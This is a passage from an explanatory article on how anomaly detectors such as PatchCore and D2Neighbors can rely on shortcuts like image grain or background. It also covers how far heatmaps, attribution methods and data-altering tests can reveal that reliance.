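But the bright rim doesn't prove that the detector ignored the contamination. Each rebuilt pixel can depend on the whole photograph, so the contamination may have caused the reconstruction errors at the rim. Retouching the contamination out of the photograph and checking whether those errors disappear would test this. Kauffmann and colleagues compared the maps with the masks but did not alter the photographs.

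In one image given to a deep one-class detector, a zipper is open where it should be closed, but the heatmap mainly highlights the border between the fabric and the white background. The detector's features come from VGG-16, which was trained to classify general photographs. Steps such as weighting and pooling help a classifier by making it insensitive to many small changes, but they almost certainly also compress some of the differences that could make an image abnormal. If the features barely change when the zipper's teeth separate, the score can't depend much on the teeth.

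The main evidence that the detectors' structure caused the errors is that the three detectors made different errors on the same images. But their highest-scoring categories overlap. Grid and wood appear in the table for both kernel density estimation and the autoencoder, and zipper for both kernel density estimation and the deep detector. Some categories may be hard to explain whatever the detector. A stronger test would change one part of a detector at a time, or train it on many more good images, and check whether the errors remained.

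A similar structure doesn't always lead to such a poor heatmap. In 2024, Kauffmann and colleagues found that in categories where a close relative of kernel density estimation worked well, its heatmaps fell mostly on the defects, with a smaller part in the background.

Combining detectors should help if each kind has its own weakness. In the 2020 study, Kauffmann and colleagues put the three detectors' scores on a common scale and averaged them. The combined detector had both a lower AUROC and a lower Clever Hans score than the deep one-class detector. They ranked it first when they considered both measures and expect it to generalise better, but they did not test it on images from new conditions.

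### A poor detector or a poor heatmap?

The Clever Hans score measures how much the ranking and the heatmap disagree, and a detector can score high without relying on a wrong feature.

One reason is that cosine similarity is lower when a heatmap covers only part of a defect. If the heatmap is equally bright on a tenth of the defective pixels and blank everywhere else, its similarity is $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.32$. With an AUROC of 0.95, the Clever Hans score is 63, about the same as kernel density estimation got on wood, even though this detector relies on nothing outside the defect. The striped digits may partly be such a case, because the deep detector's heatmap marks the edges of the stripes and the places where they meet the digit, and the edges are part of what the corruption added.

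Because the formula starts from the AUROC, a better detector gets a higher Clever Hans score for the same heatmap. On zippers, the deep detector's heatmaps matched the masks better than kernel density estimation's (17.5 against 7.7), but its Clever Hans score is still 21 points higher because it detects defects much better. Kernel density estimation ranks zippers only slightly better than chance, so it makes few correct predictions that could be right for the wrong reason.

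The heatmap may also misrepresent the detector. In the deep detector, relevance passes through many layers, and a different propagation rule could give a different heatmap. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, found that heatmaps can suggest a shortcut that the model does not use. They trained some image classifiers to rely on a planted feature, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of hands, and others not to. To check this reliance, they added the feature to new images and counted how often the prediction changed to the class that the feature had accompanied in training. A classifier counted as relying on the feature if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if less than 10%.

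They then compared the heatmaps of the two groups. When an image contained the planted feature, the heatmaps of normal classifiers could also mark it as important. They tested gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, so the result may not apply equally to layer-wise relevance propagation. It also doesn't apply directly to FCDD's map, whose cells add up to the score. But it is a good reason to add or remove the suspicious feature before concluding that the detector relies on it.

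A good match between a map and the defect masks can also be misleading. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tested PatchCore, a similar detector with DINOv2 features and one modelled on PaDiM. The images showed small defects and came from three imaging set-ups. Of 378 correct alarms, 230 came from cells that touched the defect's mask or were within one cell of it. Deng then compared each map with the masks of other defective images from the same set-up.

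In eight of the nine combinations of detector and set-up, the maps matched the masks of other images about as often as the right masks. On one set-up, the DINOv2 detector raised an alarm and its map touched the right mask in 68.7% of cases, against 68.0% for the wrong masks. As with Lee's centre prior, a map can match the masks just by being bright where defects usually appear. The match was much more specific on photographs of magnetic tiles, where the map of a patch-memory detector with WideResNet-50 features touched the right mask in 26.0% of cases and the wrong ones in 5.8%. A Clever Hans score is not corrected for matches with wrong masks, so it can be too low as well as too high.

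### Wrong features in a different place from the defect

In all these cases, the suspicious feature lies at least partly away from the defect. The watermark is in the corner, the fences are beside the horses, the bottle's bright details are around its outside, and the zipper's border is away from its opening. Wood grain covers the whole board, but most of it is far from the holes. A viewer who knows where the defect is can therefore see that the map highlights something else, but the map would look right if the wrong feature were on the defect itself.

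Maps can also help explain false alarms on good products, where any bright region is suspicious. *Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a detector that sometimes marks background interference as a defect, for instance in photos of wood, screws and metal nuts. *Multi-Flow* (2025) addresses the same risk by using a separate network to cut the product out of its background, so dust beside the product can't affect training.

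A less obvious case in Deng's results involves a built-in map. On one set-up, PatchCore was tested on 41 images of small defects with each of three training splits, 123 trials in all. It correctly raised an alarm in 43 of them, but the cell that set the score touched the defect in only 3.

Ordinary irregularities elsewhere in the images probably can't explain this, because they should trigger alarms about as often on good images. PatchCore flagged 35.0% of the defective images but only 6.8% of the good ones. Something else may distinguish the defective images, such as how they were taken or damage that nobody marked. PatchCore's large receptive fields are another possible cause, because they let a defect affect cells some distance away. Deng does not identify the cause. Comparing the highest-scoring cell with the mask would reveal the mismatch, which the image-level AUROC of 0.860 would not.

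People can miss the wrong feature even when it occupies its own part of the image. Adebayo and colleagues gave roughly 200 people different kinds of explanation and asked whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanations helped people who had not been told about possible shortcuts. Among those who had been told, heatmaps still did not help. Only a method that measures how much a model depends on a named concept did, and only for visible shortcuts. Liznerski and colleagues had an advantage because they already knew about the watermark when they looked at FCDD's maps.

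Grouping similar maps can reveal a wrong feature that people miss when they inspect the maps by eye. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped a classifier's heatmaps for horses and found four patterns: the horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in portrait pictures, and the tag in landscape pictures. The same method showed that their neural network recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding added at the edges of photographs to make them square. Although the padding was well away from the aeroplanes, the researchers had missed it when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

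## Which kinds of wrong reliance do maps leave hidden?

A map shows where a score comes from, but not which property of that place raised it. If a map is bright on a scratch, the detector may be responding to the scratch's shape, to glare or to grain in the photograph. Other features, such as the brightness of the whole picture or the number of nuts in a bag, have no specific location.

### A heatmap on the defect and a score full of noise

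In their 2024 study of unsupervised learning, Kauffmann and colleagues examined a detector whose heatmaps fell mostly on the defects and partly on the background. The figures here come from the preprint, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2025.

The detector, D2Neighbors, is closely related to kernel density estimation and scores a photograph by its squared pixel distances to the training photographs of good products. On five MVTec AD categories (bottle, capsule, pill, toothbrush and wood), it reached an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines the share of flagged products that are defective with the share of defective products that the detector flags, and unlike AUROC, it depends on the cut-off for flagging a product.

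The heatmaps, which came from layer-wise relevance propagation, gave no clue to what the detector was responding to in the background.

To find out, Kauffmann and colleagues divided the score among patterns instead of pixels. Any photograph is a sum of fixed wave patterns, from a uniform grey through broad stripes to fine checks. The discrete cosine transform computes how much of each pattern a photograph contains, and its inverse rebuilds the photograph exactly. They put both steps before the detector, which leaves every score unchanged but lets them trace relevance back through the inverse and stop at the patterns.

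Let $d=x-u_j$ be the difference between a new photograph and the good photograph $u_j$, and let $v_k$ be pattern $k$. The patterns are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, so

$$\lVert d\rVert^2=\sum_i d_i^2=\sum_k (v_k\cdot d)^2 .$$

The first sum divides the squared distance among pixels and the second divides it among patterns. With two pixels, the patterns are a flat one, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and an alternating one, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The table shows how each sum divides the distance for two photographs.

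| Difference from the good photograph | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Flat pattern | Alternating pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Of the two photographs, one is evenly brighter than the good one and the other has fine grain. Their pixel heatmaps are identical, and only the patterns distinguish them.

The method can also give each combination of pixel $i$ and pattern $k$ its own share:

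$$R_{ik}=\sum_j\frac{d_i\,v_{ki}\,(v_k\cdot d)}{\epsilon+\lVert d\rVert^2}\,R_j .$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of good photograph $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose there is one good photograph and the difference is (3, 1). The first pixel's 9 points split into 6 for the flat pattern and 3 for the alternating one, and the second pixel's single point splits into 2 and −1. Adding each pixel's shares over all patterns gives the ordinary heatmap, while adding only the shares for the fine patterns gives a heatmap of fine detail.

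For D2Neighbors, the real defects appeared mostly in patterns of medium fineness. The background contributions came mostly from the finest patterns, along with the edge of the bottle, the print on the capsule, specks on the pill, stripes in the wood and single bristles of the toothbrush, none of which is normally a defect.

### What happened when the grain disappeared

The amount of fine detail in a shrunken photograph depends on the resizing method. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one pixel and discards those around it, so the noise remains. Antialiased resizing averages neighbouring pixels, and averaging 16 pixels with independent noise reduces the noise variance to a sixteenth.

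Kauffmann and colleagues trained and validated D2Neighbors on photographs resized by the nearest-neighbour method, then tested it on photographs resized with antialiasing. A factory could make the same change by switching image libraries. Although the antialiased images were of better quality, the average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the detector missed 26% of defective products, up from 4%.

Cleaner photographs can make a detector miss defects. Suppose grain adds 40 points to every score, a defect adds 12 and the cut-off is 46. A good product scores 40 and passes, while a defective one scores 52 and fails. After the switch to cleaner photographs, the stored photographs still have grain but the new ones have almost none, so grain adds only about 20 points. The defective product now scores about 32 and passes.

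It still scores 12 points more than a good product, so a new cut-off would catch it. The reported F1 scores therefore don't show how much of the loss came from a worse ranking and how much from an outdated cut-off. The preprint reports that scores fell for every image, which at least partly fits an outdated cut-off.

As a remedy, Kauffmann and colleagues blurred every photograph, during training and afterward, with an 11-pixel-wide Gaussian filter placed in front of the detector. They also tried versions of D2Neighbors that add up the absolute values or fourth powers of differences instead of their squares, and tested PatchCore.

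| Detector | Original resizing | Antialiased resizing | Antialiased resizing, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, squares | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Raising pixel differences to a higher power makes faint, widespread ones count for less. If grain changes 10,000 pixels by 0.05 and a defect changes 100 pixels by 0.8, the grain makes up 86% of the total with absolute differences, 28% with squares and 0.2% with fourth powers. The fourth-power version still lost 0.08, so this is only part of the explanation.

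Blurring also slightly improved the squared version on the original photographs (from 0.92 to 0.94). The detector therefore didn't need the fine detail to find these defects, which is good evidence that relying on it was a mistake. The result might not hold for hairline scratches, which a blur this wide could erase. The experiment also covers only the five categories where D2Neighbors already did well.

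### PatchCore has a map, but nobody in this study read it

The fall in PatchCore's F1 score from 0.92 to 0.85 is the evidence most relevant to the detectors that factories use. But Kauffmann and colleagues computed attributions only for D2Neighbors, and they did not examine PatchCore's built-in map. Their experiment therefore shows that PatchCore depends on fine detail, but not what its map looked like.

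Toothbrushes accounted for about three-quarters of the fall, dropping from 0.89 to 0.64, while the other four categories lost between 0.01 and 0.04 each. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that PatchCore responds strongly to the pattern of bristles, and that antialiasing weakened the thin bent bristles that make a brush defective until they no longer affected PatchCore's features. If so, PatchCore was responding to the actual defect, but in a fragile way. With the blur, toothbrushes reached 0.98, which suggests that the defect can be detected without the finest detail.

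The built-in map would probably not have revealed the fragility in advance. Each cell holds one number for its position, with no breakdown of what contributed to it. A bright cell on a bent bristle therefore looks the same whether the distance comes from the bend, which survives a change of software, or from the sharpness of the hair, which doesn't.

An attribution method can divide it further, among any set of quantities from which the photograph can be rebuilt. For example, one could pass the distance at PatchCore's highest-scoring cell back through the network to the cosine patterns. That heatmap would have the problems of propagating relevance through many layers, which D2Neighbors avoids because it has no feature network.

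An engineer who prefers to keep the built-in map can instead change the photograph and recompute the map. For instance, comparing a brush's maps before and after a slight blur would show which cells depend on fine detail. But the engineer would only think to run this test after suspecting that the detector relies on fine detail.

### Brightness everywhere

A change of lamp alters every pixel, and a heatmap's colour scaling can hide the effect. Suppose a detector sums the 784 cells of its anomaly map, a scratch adds 2.0 to each of ten cells, and a brighter lamp adds 0.05 to every cell. The scratch contributes 20 points and the lamp 39, or 66% of the total. If the software scales the colours from the map's lowest value to its highest, the even increase disappears and the overlay shows only the scratch. The raw values would still show the increase, because the median cell would be higher than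 in other photographs, but they wouldn't show whether brightness, colour or focus had changed.

A detector that takes the maximum would hardly react to the lamp, which would add only 0.05 to a score of about 2.

For a pixel-distance detector, the cosine patterns handle this case well because an even change of brightness falls entirely on the flat pattern, as in the two-pixel example. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that attributing a score to brightness does not work as well for image classifiers.

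In one experiment, researchers trained networks to tell animals from vehicles, using 15,000 photographs of each. In one training set, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles, which made lightness a shortcut. The resulting classifiers had an AUROC of 0.97 on test photographs where lightness was linked to the class in the same way, and 0.64 where it was unrelated to the class. Classifiers trained on photographs where lightness never indicated the class scored about 0.89 on both tests.

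Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. They measured the share of attribution that went to lightness rather than to hue and saturation. With four of the methods, this share was higher for bright photographs than for dark ones, but hardly differed between classifiers that relied on lightness and classifiers that didn't. The fifth, deconvolution, gave different results for the classifiers that relied on lightness.

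In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues used a localized feature, a translucent watermark. They put it on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, and on half of each in another. In test photographs with the watermark, its area received about twice as much attribution per pixel as the average for the photograph, whichever set the classifier was trained on. Whether the watermark was a shortcut explained at most 3% of the variation in this attribution. Classifiers trained without watermarks gave the watermark even more attribution. A bright watermark on a heatmap is therefore weak evidence by itself that the classifier relies on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues had better evidence because they also pasted the tag from the horse pictures onto a Ferrari, and the prediction changed.

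This seems to happen partly because some methods respond to a pixel's numerical value. When Clark and colleagues stored the same photographs with dark pixels as high numbers, the watermark received less attribution than the same area without it under three of the five methods, at least for most of the classifiers. The distance rule used for D2Neighbors shouldn't have this weakness, because it depends only on the squared differences from good photographs, which stay the same when the scale is reversed. The results may also fail to carry over to anomaly detectors because all the models were classifiers and the measurements ignored whether attributions were positive or negative.

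### A missing nut has no pixels

If a bag should contain three nuts but contains two, both nuts look normal, and the place where the third might have been shows ordinary background. Every patch of the bag can therefore have a close match in PatchCore's memory bank. On MVTec LOCO, a dataset of photographs that includes wrong counts and missing or swapped parts, PatchCore's image-level AUROC is 0.797 for these logical anomalies and 0.877 for damage and dirt.

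*Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* adds a count. The detector, from September 2026, combines two PatchCore-style memories with two descriptions of the image's overall composition and a counting branch. The counting branch gives SAM3, a network that outlines whatever object a text prompt names, words such as "screw", "nut" and "washer". It counts the outlines at five levels of confidence and compares each count $c_j$ with its mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ on good photographs:

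$$s=\sum_j w_j\,\frac{|c_j-\mu_j|}{\sigma_j},\qquad w_j=\frac{1}{1+(v_j/0.25)^2},\qquad v_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{|\mu_j|+0.3}.$$

The weight $w_j$ is smaller for objects whose count varies. If a bottle normally has exactly two labels, $\sigma_j$ has its minimum value, 0.3, and the weight is 0.79. A bottle with no labels adds 0.79 × 2/0.3, or about 5.2. If a breakfast box normally contains 40 flakes of granola with a standard deviation of 12, a box with 28 flakes adds only 0.4.

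The detector divides each branch's score by the 99th percentile of that branch's scores on good photographs, so a value above 1 is unusual in any branch. It then combines the five values $\hat s_b$ as $(\sum_b \hat s_b^6)^{1/6}$, which stays close to the largest value. If the composition and counting branches dominate, the output includes the most unusual count, such as "label: 0 vs. 2", and outlines of the parts the detector counted. If the patch memories dominate, the output shows their distance map.

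The count gives an inspector information that no heatmap of the bag could. A built-in map of patch distances may stay dark. An attribution method would have to spread the score over what is in the image, and highlighting on the two remaining nuts would be hard to interpret.

But the count is not always the reason for the score. Suppose a composition branch has a value of 1.5, the counting branch has 1.2, and the others are near zero. The combined score is 1.56, and it would be 1.50 without the counting branch. The output would still include a count, because both branches belong to the logical group. In the paper's test, removing the counting branch lowered the AUROC for logical anomalies only from 0.890 to 0.856, so the other branches detect most of them without counting.

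The counts can also be wrong. SAM3 found different numbers of nuts in two good photographs of bags with identical contents, because it separates small, similar parts poorly. The AUROC for logical anomalies in screw bags was 0.772, the lowest of the five categories. For pushpins, the detector correctly classified anomalies as logical or structural in 52.9% of cases, little better than chance.

### Normal for the wrong reason

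Missed defects usually lie in the dark parts of an anomaly map, where people rarely look for an explanation. A memory-bank detector gives a patch a low score when its feature is close to a stored one. The map shows how close the two features are but not what the patches have in common, which might be irrelevant to defects.

Kauffmann and colleagues studied this question for whole images using BiLRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation that divides the similarity of two images among pairs of features, one from each image. They applied it to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, and found that X-rays of two COVID patients counted as similar largely because both images carried text annotations. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP's features wrongly diagnosed COVID in 40% of the uninfected patients from the more varied of its two data sources.

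General-purpose networks had a similar problem. CLIP relied on a logo when comparing garbage trucks, and adding that logo to all the truck pictures reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on its features from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the ten internal channels that responded most to text brought accuracy back to 85.0%. In photographs of people holding fish, CLIP and two other networks responded to the people and hardly to the fish.

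These experiments tested classifiers, so they don't show that anomaly detectors built on such features miss defects for this reason. But some detectors, including MRAD, use CLIP features, and a damaged package could plausibly pass as normal because its printed text matches that of normal packages. The built-in map shows only the distance between a patch and its nearest stored neighbour, while BiLRP could in principle explain why they match if an engineer used it to compare the two.

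### Do people find a shortcut they don't suspect?

In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, people rating dog-breed classifiers did not reliably reject one that relied on a planted feature, though heatmaps had a small effect on their ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant definitely recommending the classifier, the faulty one's median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with heatmaps. The median was also 3 for people who knew about possible shortcuts.

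Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a heatmap can confirm a visible shortcut if someone already suspects it and computes heatmaps for images that contain it. Heatmaps for images without the feature don't reveal the shortcut. When they trained classifiers to rely on a blurred background, none of the heatmap methods reliably indicated this, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

Later evidence from medicine supports this. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial, published in 2023, with 457 hospital clinicians. They diagnosed patients who had respiratory failure, with and without a model's suggestions, and half of them also received heatmaps on the chest X-rays. Their accuracy without help was about 73%. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. Deliberately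 biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not help the clinicians recover.

One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Age has no location on an X-ray, so a clinician would have had to infer from the highlighted bone that the model was in effect estimating age.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps often improved clinicians' opinion of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations based on similar cases or on named concepts did better in several studies, though the reviewers consider the evidence methodologically fragile.

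These studies mostly tested post-hoc explanations of classifiers. Built-in maps might help people more because they follow the score more closely, but the clinicians struggled to interpret what a highlighted region meant, and viewers of a built-in map also have to work that out themselves.

Several newer tools try to supply the missing interpretation:

- *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes a method that adds up heatmap values within meaningful segments of each image and collects the results in a table for many images. It found shortcuts that were present in only a small fraction of the images.
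- Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, go further for sound recordings. Their method cuts out the segments that explain a classifier's decisions, has several audio-language models describe them in words, and uses a language model to extract recurring concepts. A person then checks the list for anything that shouldn't matter.

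Either approach could probably also start from a built-in anomaly map, since it needs only a set of highlighted regions. Both work only if the wrong feature is a region that someone can outline or name.

Grouping similar heatmaps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, doesn't require names. But Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that their grouping method struggled when features were complex or when examples without the shortcut were very rare. If a factory photographs nearly all its defective parts on one machine, the few photographed elsewhere might not form their own group.

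*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* likewise says that shortcuts, especially complex ones, are difficult to detect with standard explanation tools, and that systematically altering the data is a more direct way to explore a model's behaviour. One such test resized the MVTec AD photographs differently and showed, without using a map, that PatchCore depends on fine detail.
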